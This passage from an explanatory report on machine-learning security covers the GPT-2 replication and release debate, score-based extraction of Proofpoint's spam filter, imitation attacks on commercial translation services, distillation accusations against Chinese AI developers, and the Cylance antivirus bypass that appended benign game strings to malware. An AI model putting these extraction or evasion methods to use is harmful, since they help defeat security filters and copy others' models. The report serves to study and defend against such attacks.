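where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The more probability the model puts on the right tokens, the smaller the loss.

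The students also needed a substitute for WebText, the collection of web pages that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) had used to train GPT-2. OpenAI had kept the collection private but disclosed that it mainly selected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit in posts that had received at least three points from other users. It used the points as an easily collected sign that a person had found the page worth reading. Anyone could apply the same rule, because Reddit is public.

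Gokaslan and Cohen started with Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts, and took the links with more than three upvotes. They dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They also dropped Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it and a model trained on the test material can score misleadingly well. Software then extracted the text from each page and discarded anything not in English.

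Popular articles appear on many websites, so the students next removed near-duplicates. Comparing every pair in a collection of 8 million documents, the size of WebText, would take about 32 trillion comparisons. The students used locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar documents matching short codes, so only those with matching codes need comparing. They represented each document by its sequences of five consecutive tokens and removed documents whose similarity to another exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then removed documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent, and published the result as the OpenWebText corpus.

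Google donated the computing power through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme. The students estimated that training would have cost about $50,000 at market prices for cloud computing, and added that slower methods would be considerably cheaper.

Gokaslan and Cohen used OpenAI's paper and its encoder, the program that splits text into tokens, which the company had published with the small models. They did not steal any weights or query the withheld model. They tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers about missing details, without success. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI, in turn, was largely unable to find out how far other groups' replications had progressed. The withheld weights remained secret throughout. But withholding them relied on the assumption that few outsiders could build a model that did the same job, and that assumption failed.

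### How close the copy came

Researchers usually compare language models by their perplexity, which is e<sup>L</sup>, where L is the loss defined above, measured on text set aside for testing. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in three successive positions probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

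Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. For GPT-2, OpenAI reported 8.6 on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage), 18.34 on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), and 35.76 on the Penn Treebank (newspaper text).

A similar score was not guaranteed, as an attempt in Munich a few months earlier had shown. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on donated Google hardware. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he put his own spending at €600 to €800 and his time at about 200 hours. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers he kept it private, and with OpenAI's help he measured it properly. His *Addendum* gives these perplexities, with GPT-2's scores slightly different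 from those OpenAI had published:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 |

Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he thought his model probably wrote worse text than the smallest GPT-2. He had guessed at settings missing from the paper, such as how the size of the training adjustments changes over time. He had also used a different method for making those adjustments, because OpenAI's needed more memory than he had. His first tests had overstated the model's quality, partly because some of the test text was also in its training data. The Brown students probably did better in part because they started from code and settings that another team had already gotten working.

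Their data still differed from OpenAI's. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, because OpenAI had not published them. After they had built OpenWebText, OpenAI released a sample of 260,000 WebText documents, which were 40 to 1,024 tokens long. Documents in OpenWebText were at least 128 tokens long, with no upper limit.

Perplexity is also an average, so two models with the same score can assign quite different probabilities to a particular sentence and continue the same prompt differently. It doesn't measure how convincing readers find the text, which mattered more for disinformation. The sample that Gokaslan and colleagues published continues a rant against recycling, but it shifts between objections and endorsements and ends with an appeal to join a recycling network. One sample isn't enough to rank two models, though this one has the kind of lapse that OpenAI had described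 in GPT-2.

### The argument over withholding the model

Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to reproduce, and that since two beginners had reproduced it, many other people could too. They also argued that defenders needed access to large language models because these were the best available means of detecting machine-written text.

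The argument about detection came from the Grover researchers, who had found that the best existing detectors distinguished Grover's articles from real news with 73% accuracy. Grover's largest version reached 92% on articles by Grover models, and the researchers concluded that the best generators were also the best detectors.

OpenAI's experiments only partly supported this. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text. It recognised the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and consistently beat detectors of equal capacity based on GPT-2 itself. In May, OpenAI had also published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, including texts from the withheld versions, so defenders could train a detector without the weights. But fixed samples are a poor guide to what an attacker can do by training the model further.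 When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detection methods fell to 76%. Outside researchers needed the weights to study such changes in the full model.

Even 95% accuracy is too low for a large website. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written texts, it will raise 50,000 false alarms for every million genuine posts. OpenAI thought a detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy in practice, along with human judgement and information about the accounts posting the texts.

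OpenAI defended the delay by saying it gave the company time to study the risks of each version and gave others time to prepare. Its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid release strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released the smaller model.

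OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019, about two and a half months after the Brown release and on the same day as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". There was some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for it. The company said it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models since August, so the Brown release doesn't seem to have changed the timetable.

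Two of the research partners had meanwhile tested how GPT-2 might be misused. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version with 774 million parameters and 6.07 for the one with 355 million. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI was more inclined to release it. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could generate propaganda for four ideologies, though not that any extremist group had tried this.

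The lack of observed misuse doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile. OpenAI monitored public forums, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The public also had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months, so both OpenAI and its critics would have predicted little harm from the largest one. OpenAI could credit the delay, while its critics could say there had been little to prevent.

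The disagreement continued after the release. Looking back on GPT-2 in 2024, Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's February announcement, warned against using imagined future risks, whose severity is hard to predict, to justify present policy (quoted in Willison 2024). He still supported the announcement's proposal that governments monitor AI more systematically. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers continue to recommend staged release, but also that Stability AI's attempt at it failed. The company first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Better security can guard against leaks, but it would not have stopped the Brown students from rebuilding GPT-2.

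### Whether it belongs in a catalogue of attacks

MITRE included the case in ATLAS as an exercise. PromptRiskDB's *GPT-2 Model Replication* reproduces the record, which lists the steps as gathering documentation, obtaining Grover, rebuilding the dataset and training the model. The record overstates the dataset step, since the researchers built only an approximation of the dataset described in the GPT-2 paper and could not check how well it matched.

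The case meets none of the three tests for an attack set out earlier. Only research partners could use the original 1.5-billion-parameter model when the students published their copy, so the original was not in service in the ordinary sense. The students had no hostile intent and explained their work openly. There is no evidence that the copy harmed anyone.

The argument for including this case depends on what someone else could have done. According to the ATLAS record, a bad actor could have followed the same procedure and used the resulting model for malicious purposes. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, this could have happened before the security community was prepared. Both points are reasonable, because a developer that withholds a model for safety wants to keep its capability from people who would misuse it, and an equivalent model provides that capability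 as well as a stolen file would.

AVID classes the case as "model theft", which is misleading because the students took nothing from OpenAI. If building an equivalent model from a published paper counts as an attack, so does much ordinary science. Researchers reproduce one another's results to check them, and competitors routinely build products that do the same job. The case is more accurately described as a failed assumption about secrecy, and it is useful in a security catalogue as a warning to developers who rely on the same assumption.

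The terms add to the confusion because MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* uses "replication" to mean model extraction, the practice at issue in recent disputes over "distillation". The owner of a service can limit or monitor the queries that extraction needs, but here OpenAI had no queries to monitor. The ATLAS data instead suggest that developers limit what they publish about their models and training data. Publishing less would have made OpenAI's claims harder for outsiders to check, and the students would still have had Grover's code and settings, which OpenAI did not control.

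### What a model of GPT-2's quality costs now

The difficulty of replicating a model protects it only while training an equivalent is expensive. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has calculated how far the price has fallen (quoted in Willison, 2026). He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, or about $43,000 in total. This is close to the Brown students' estimate for their own model.

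In January 2026 Karpathy reported that nanochat, his open-source training program, had produced a better model than GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, for about $73. The price had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or roughly 2.5 each year. As recently as October 2025, training a model slightly better than GPT-2 took about 12 hours at $24 an hour, or $288, according to Willison in *nanochat*. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes the overall fall to better hardware, software, algorithms and training data.

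*Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) gives an even lower figure, but for training the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released from the start.

The $73 model also differs from GPT-2 in design and training data, and Karpathy compared the two by their CORE score, which combines 22 tests, instead of by perplexity. The $73 is therefore the cost of matching GPT-2's general quality rather than replicating it. It covers only a successful run with a recipe that already works and leaves out the years of experiments that produced the recipe, which can matter a lot, as Leahy's model shows.

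Contributors to nanochat have since cut the training time further. RepoPilot, an automated guide to software projects, lists a 1.65-hour run from 14 March 2026, which would cost about $40 at $24 an hour. Karpathy's figure of $73 is better documented.

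## Copying a spam filter and translation services from their outputs, 2019 to 2020

An attacker who extracts a model has to query the original, unlike the students who rebuilt GPT-2. The attacker trains a surrogate on the answers and then studies the surrogate offline. In 2019 two security consultants copied a commercial spam filter this way. In 2020 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley did the same with the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran.

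### Why scores reveal more than decisions

Suppose a spam filter looks for three features in an email, A, B and C, and computes

score = β + w<sub>A</sub>x<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>x<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>C</sub>x<sub>C</sub>

Each x is the number of times a feature occurs, each w is that feature's weight, and β is the score of an email with none of the features. The filter blocks any email that scores 40 or more. An attacker who knows neither β nor the weights sends four test emails.

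| Test email | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None of the features | 20 | delivered |
| A once | 50 | blocked |
| B once | 12 | delivered |
| C once | 25 | delivered |

If the attacker sees the scores, subtraction shows that β is 20, A adds 30, B takes off 8 and C adds 5. These four queries reveal the whole model, so the attacker can work out that an email containing A once and B twice would score 20 + 30 − 16 = 34 and get through, without having to send it.

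An attacker who sees only the decisions learns that A can get an email blocked, but can't tell B from C, even though one helps and the other hurts. To tell them apart, the attacker has to add each to borderline emails and search for the point where the decision flips. A decision has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 999 can carry almost ten.

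An attacker also cannot learn the model's scale from its decisions, however many queries they send, because doubling every weight and the gap between β and the threshold would leave all decisions the same. This hardly matters to a spammer, who only needs to know where the threshold lies.

### The 2016 attacks on prediction services

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied this reasoning to commercial services. Amazon, BigML and others let customers upload data, trained a model on it and answered queries about new cases. Their answers included precise confidence values. In logistic regression, a common type of classifier, the confidence value is

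p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·x + β)</sup>)

where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is a linear score like the one above. A confidence of 0.93, for example, corresponds to a score of 2.59. A model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 random queries are very likely to be enough.

Copying two logistic regression models on Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the longer attack lasted two and a half minutes. The copies gave the same outputs as the originals on every input tested.

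BigML's models were decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests and follow a different path depending on the results. No equation gives the structure of a tree, so Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify the path. They changed one feature at a time, and a new value meant that the input had taken a different path. They copied the credit-risk model mentioned at the start of the report this way. At BigML's lowest rate, the 1,150 queries would have cost between 12 cents and $6, depending on the subscription.

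An obvious countermeasure is to return only the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues tested this and still obtained copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but for some types of model they needed up to 100 times as many queries. They extended an earlier method that Lowd and Meek had devised for attacking linear classifiers that return only decisions.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked real services, but the models they targeted were ones they had trained in their own accounts on public data. They informed the affected companies in February 2016. They suggested that a real attacker might do this to avoid paying for queries, to learn about the training data, or to prepare an evasion attack.

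### Proofpoint's spam filter

The Proofpoint case combined extraction with evasion. Proofpoint sells email filtering to organisations. Its Email Protection product scored incoming messages and wrote the scores into their headers, technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Customers used the headers to see the filter's results in their other systems.

In *42*, a talk at the security conference DerbyCon on 7 September, Landers and Pearce (2019), both of the consultancy Silent Break Security, discussed how red teams could use machine learning. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes the accompanying code as designed to attack Proofpoint's scoring system. The code included the scored emails that Pearce and Landers had collected.

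According to MITRE ATLAS, after noticing the scores, the researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the headers. Each header contained several scores, and the researchers chose one that correlated with the spam, phishing and core engine scores. The chosen score usually ranged from 1 to 999, and higher values meant safer emails, the reverse of the example above.

They then converted each email into a bag of words, a feature vector that records which words occur but not their order. They used these vectors and the scores to train a neural network, a type of model that can represent more complicated relationships than a weighted sum. With enough examples, such a model learns to predict the scores, although nobody can solve for it by subtraction.

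The researchers searched the surrogate for the words that most raised or lowered an email's score. Several of the score-improving words that ATLAS lists have no obvious connection with safety, so a spammer would have been unlikely to guess them. Because a bag of words ignores order and meaning, a sender can add favourable words without changing what the email asks the reader to do. The researchers used these findings to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real filter.

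On 30 March 2020 the flaw received an entry, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), in the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, an attacker could use the headers to build a copy of the filter and craft emails that score better, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint confirmed that all versions of Email Protection were affected, but rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an interim value the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it had no part in detecting malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. The "vast majority" of customers also used a newer engine that continuously adjusted its scoring for each recipient, and a copy trained on old scores could not track these changes.

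Proofpoint also explained that outsiders could obtain the scores by writing to an address that did not exist, because a customer's own mail server might return the message with the headers attached. The company advised customers to have the filter reject such messages before they reached that server. Customers could also switch the headers off, which Proofpoint said did not affect the filter's performance.

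Proofpoint's reply leaves little doubt about the leak but weakens the claim that the filter was bypassed. A better interim score doesn't necessarily get an email delivered, and the ATLAS record doesn't include the number of malicious emails that arrived, the surrogate's accuracy or the number of emails used to train it. Proofpoint gave no measurements of how quickly its updates would make a copy useless. Its severity rating lists a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, although the copy was made to evade the filter.

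ATLAS classifies the case as an exercise, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*. The filter was in commercial use, but these records give no sign that criminals used the method or that a customer was harmed.

### Imitating three translation services

A translation service returns text without scores, but that text is far more informative than a yes-or-no decision because each word or piece of a word is a choice among thousands. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) tested how much of a commercial system they could copy from its translations.

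They measured quality with BLEU, a standard score that compares a translation with a reference, usually one by a human translator:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub>p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p<sub>2</sub> is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on. BP lowers the score of translations that are too short and otherwise equals 1. With shares of 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2 and a BP of 1, the score is about 37. Good translations often score no higher, since two translators rarely choose the same words.

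Wallace and colleagues first tried copying their own models to find out what an attacker has to know. Their original scored 34.6 on translations of TED talks from German into English. A copy with a different architecture, trained on queries from an unrelated collection of texts, scored 33.8. The copy needed three times as much data, but an attacker evidently doesn't have to know the original's architecture or training data.

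The researchers used each commercial service to translate about 4.5 million English sentences from a public research collection into German. They trained one copy per service on these translations and tested it on news, which resembled the training sentences, and on TED talks, which did not.

| BLEU score | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: original | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News: copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
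| TED talks: original | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| TED talks: copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| News: copy measured against the original's output | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

The last row shows that the copies also resembled the originals in word choice. In the earlier experiments, two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. That score is only a rough comparison because it comes from a different language direction and different texts.

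Nepali is a harder test because far less translated text exists. Wallace and colleagues sent Google about 2.1 million Nepali sentences and used the translations to train a copy. The copy scored 22.0 on translation into English, compared with 22.1 for Google and 15.1 for the best public system at the time. Someone without the means to build a good Nepali translator could therefore have made one from Google's translations.

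At the official prices, translating the 4.5 million English sentences would have cost $12,803 at Google and $6,000 at Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker who automated the free public web page could do it for about $10 in rented computing time. The estimate assumes five seconds per sentence and no limit on the number of requests, and it leaves out the cost of training the copy. It is better evidence for their point about missing limits than for the total cost of a translation system.

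### Errors that carried over

Wallace and colleagues then used the copies to look for inputs that the real services would mistranslate. Because they had each copy's parameters, they could calculate which replacement for each word would push the translation towards a chosen error, try the most promising ones and repeat. They sent the resulting inputs to the real services.

In one test, the researchers tried to change a word in the translation to its opposite. In another, they turned a sentence into gibberish that still produced the original translation, which could be a threat or an insult. Each test used 200 sentences.

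| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning: succeeded on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Of these, also succeeded on the real service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Gibberish: succeeded on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Of these, also succeeded on the real service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The second and fourth rows are shares of the successes, so the overall rates are lower. For Google, 22.0% of 87.5% is about 19% of the sentences translated with the opposite meaning. An attacker who can try many sentences needs only one that works. In one published example, changing a single number in a plea for help in extreme heat made Google give the temperature as 22°C.

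Wallace and colleagues also searched for short phrases that would disrupt the translation of any sentence. One phrase made Systran's translations almost unrecognisable. Their BLEU score against Systran's earlier translations was 5.46, compared with about 60 for random additions of the same length. Another phrase made Bing omit both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 cases.

Models built for the same task share some weaknesses, so Wallace and colleagues tested how much the copying helped. They developed attacks on an ordinary translation model that they had trained on public data. These attacks worked on Google's system 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks developed on the copy.

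The researchers reported the vulnerabilities to all three companies, proposed a defence, and deleted the copies and the data. Their paper does not mention a reply. The attacks worked on the live services in April 2020, but the researchers used their own sentences, so the attacks did not give any users a wrong translation.

### Misleading the copy, and what it costs

The proposed defence relies on the fact that most sentences have several acceptable translations. The service returns one that is nearly as good as its first choice but worse for training a copy. Each example in training shifts a model's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. If g is the gradient from the first choice and g′ the gradient from an alternative, the service looks for the alternative with the lowest

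cos(g, g′) = (g · g′) / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

The value is 1 if both translations would change the copy in the same direction, and it falls as the directions diverge. The service doesn't have the attacker's model, so it estimates the gradients using ten saved versions of a model of its own. For each sentence, it generates 100 alternatives, discards those too different from the first choice, and compares the rest. If none remain or the difference in direction is small, it keeps the first choice, which happened for 62% to 73% of sentences.

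At one setting, the defence lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's own from 34.6 to 33.8. This gave the owner an advantage of about one point, but honest customers got slightly worse translations and the service needed much more computation. At the strictest setting, the share of gibberish attacks that carried over from the copy to the service fell from 38% to 27%. Even a very good defence probably could not have brought that share to zero, because two models trained separately on different halves of the data still shared 11.5% of such errors.

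Wallace and colleagues tested this only on their own models, with a copy of the same design as the original. They also considered simpler measures. Limiting queries slows an attacker down, and monitoring for unusual queries may flag honest users with unusual texts. An owner can also plant deliberate errors and look for them in a suspected copy, but further training of the copy can remove the errors.

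### Accusations against Chinese developers, 2025 and 2026

Wallace and colleagues argued that companies do copy each other's systems, citing Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing had copied its search results, which Microsoft denied. Recent disputes concern the distillation of chatbots, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor does it through their interfaces.

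OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after DeepSeek's inexpensive R1 model caused a sensation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese firms got around its access restrictions using "third-party routers", intermediaries that pass on requests. Just Security adds that OpenAI blamed DeepSeek employees for developing such methods.

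On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

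Anthropic said the traffic stood out because it was heavy, repetitive and concentrated on a few skills, such as programming. Some prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. This reasoning helps someone copy a model in much the same way as the scores in Proofpoint's headers, because it reveals more than the final result.

In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. In September it named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Hacker News. US agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory of 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026),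 so the accusations no longer come only from competitors.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Alibaba had not answered questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state-affiliated newspaper, when the paper published its article in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. His comments do not settle whether the accounts existed or who controlled them.

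Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures are more specific than anything OpenAI had published. But they come from the accuser's private records, so outsiders can't readily check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it has long supported export restrictions on China. Even if the attribution is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of the material went into training or how much it improved the resulting models. Wallace and colleagues could answer that question for translation because they had the copies and could test them against the originals. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry as a whole owes to distillation.

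Some descriptions claim more than the evidence supports. Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying that China is "in effect" stealing the weights of American models. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact parameters of some simple models, but distillation trains a different set of weights to behave similarly, without revealing the original weights. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three companies of violating corporate law, but the statement it quotes mentions only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. American developers also use distillation, and Computer Weekly points out that they are accused of training their own models on other people's data without permission.

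## Getting malware past Cylance's classifier, 2019

On 18 July 2019 two researchers in Sydney announced that they could get most malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a machine learning classifier. They did it by adding harmless text to the malicious files. Cylance installed its model on customers' computers, where anyone who bought the product could examine it, whereas the researchers who studied Proofpoint's spam filter had to train a surrogate from its scores.

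According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance ranked about eighth among companies that protect individual computers, and BlackBerry had bought it that year for $1.4 billion. Cylance's main selling point was its machine learning model. Traditional antivirus programs look for signatures, sequences of code unique to a known piece of malware, so the vendor has to analyse each new threat and send out an update. Cylance claimed its model could detect malicious files two years before anyone wrote them.

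A test that Cylance commissioned from the testing company SE Labs gave the claim some support. In it, a 2015 version of the software detected ransomware and other malware that did not appear until 2016 and 2018. But the test measured only how well the model classified new files, and malware is harder to catch when its authors have studied the model.

### How the product scored a program

Skylight Cyber, the company of researchers Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, describes the scoring in detail in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019).

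The product first extracted properties from a Windows program file. Some were simple, such as the number and names of the file's sections. Others took more work, such as the number of functions the program called that are useful for process injection (running code inside another program).

The product then compared each property with a list of known values. A match triggered an action, which raised or lowered one or more entries in the feature vector. For example, the product checked a file's date stamp against 3,523 date ranges, each with its own action, and had a separate action for dates outside all of them. The finished vector held about 7,000 numbers and was the only input to the main score.

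Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the engine looked at 4 million features. Skylight Cyber supposed that Cylance had started with a much larger set and kept the 7,000 features that best separated malicious from benign files, so the two figures may describe different stages of that selection.

Three matrices, which are tables of weights, turned the vector x into a score:

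h<sub>1</sub> = σ(Ax), h<sub>2</sub> = σ(Bh<sub>1</sub>), score = σ(Ch<sub>2</sub>)

Matrix A combined the 7,000 features into 256 values, h<sub>1</sub>. Matrix B combined those into another 256, h<sub>2</sub>, and matrix C reduced these to one number between −1 and +1. The product's log showed this number multiplied by 1,000, so scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most benign. Matrix A had about 1.8 million weights (7,000 × 256), B had 65,536, and C had 256.

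The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped function that maps any number into a fixed range. It lets the effect of one feature depend on the others. Without it, the three multiplications would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, like the one in the spam filter example, and the 256 intermediate values would add nothing. These steps are exactly those of a basic neural network, though Ashkenazy and Zini, who wrote that they were not AI experts, thought the matrices might be an approximation of one.

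A second mechanism could overrule the score. Cylance called it "centroids" and had patented it. Luan, Wolff and Wallace (2019), in *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval*, describe a model that divides files into malicious and benign but leaves some clean files on the malicious side and some malicious files on the clean side. To correct this, the vendor looks for clusters of similar files that the model gets wrong and draws a region around each. A new file that falls into such a region gets the region's label, whatever the model's verdict. A file x is inside if

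√(Σ<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>)²) ≤ r

where c is the centre of the cluster and r is the radius of the region. The vendor draws a region that clears files only around clusters without any known malware, and it splits regions that are too large into smaller ones.

In Cylance's product, this worked as a list of exceptions with a few dozen entries. It was hard to abuse because the distance adds up differences across thousands of features. A file that differs from the centre by only 0.1 on each of 7,000 features is √(7,000 × 0.01), or about 8.4, away from it. A file that differs by 2 on one feature and matches on the rest is only 2 away. To qualify for an exception, malware would have had to resemble a listed program in almost every respect.

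### What the researchers learned from the installed product

Ashkenazy and Zini effectively had white-box access. The product's detailed log showed them each file's exact score. The model was encrypted, but the software that decrypted it came with the product, and they could use Cylance's own code to score any file they chose. Patents and public talks helped them understand what they found. They could run as many tests as they liked on their own machine, so Cylance had no unusual queries to notice. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*) that the analysis, bypass and writing took about a week in total.

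The researchers first considered making malware resemble a program on the exception list, but gave up because too many features were hard to change. They then looked for a small group of features that were easy to change and strongly influenced the main score.

Text-based features met both conditions. Program files contain many strings, which are runs of readable characters such as error messages, menu labels and file names. Cylance's product compared every string in a file with a large table of known strings, and each match changed the feature vector.

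A program uses only the text its instructions refer to, so adding other text does not change how it runs. Most other properties are harder to fake. Reducing the number of sections in a file, for instance, means carefully reworking that particular file, and a mistake may stop it from running. As Papernot and colleagues pointed out, malware authors are normally limited to changes that keep the program working. Text features largely freed them from this constraint.

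The attacker also did not have to hide the malicious code. The product still counted all the code's suspicious properties, but the favourable evidence from the added text outweighed them.

One entry on the exception list had the name of a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had once blocked the game by mistake, added the exception as a quick fix, and later retrained the model to accept the game as well. If so, the model might have learned to treat the game's text as a strong sign that a program was harmless. When the researchers added text from the game to malicious files, the files' scores rose sharply.

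Nobody outside Cylance could check this account of how the bias arose. Permeh didn't confirm it, but he told Vice it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of features in good files. Some press reports confused the two mechanisms and implied that the added text had put malware on the exception list. According to Skylight Cyber, the list only showed which text to add, and the main model misclassified the malware.

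### One file, from −852 to +999

The researchers' main example was Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. They reported that many antivirus products failed to recognise it after they changed a single byte. Cylance's model still gave the changed, undisguised tool a score of −0.852764, or −852 in the log, which was the kind of generalisation Cylance had advertised. After they added the game's text, the same tool scored 0.9998944, or +999.

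A rough calculation shows how strong the added evidence was. Skylight Cyber found S-shaped functions of two common types in the model, and one of them, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), has the same range as the score. Suppose the last step was score = tanh(z), where z is the total of the weighted evidence. Then

z = ½ ln((1 + score) / (1 − score))

For the original file, z = ½ ln(0.147/1.853) ≈ −1.27. For the altered file, z = ½ ln(1.99989/0.000106) ≈ +4.92. The text therefore raised the total by about 6.2, nearly five times the amount by which the original evidence had lowered it. A shift of 1.27 would have brought the file to the middle of the scale. The text supplied far more than the attack needed, so the result was close to the maximum.

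Vice reported that the score for the ransomware WannaCry rose from −1,000 to +545. It also gave scores of −799 and +998 for Mimikatz, perhaps because the researchers had tested more than one version. The unaltered score of −852 and the altered score of +999 also appear in SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware with video game*, which was based on the researchers' post. No separate laboratory had reproduced the change at that point.

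### What the success rates measure

Ashkenazy and Zini next tried the ten kinds of malware that the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit organisation, listed as the most prominent in May 2019. They reported that all ten got through. They then downloaded 384 malicious files from online collections. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about security flaws, also gives a figure from Cylance's internal tests.

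| Test | Reported by | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prominent kinds of malware | Skylight Cyber | 100% |
| 384 files, text added once | Vice | about 84% |
| 384 files, text added several times | Skylight Cyber | 88.54% |
| Malicious files, as reported to or read by CERT | CERT/CC | about 85% |
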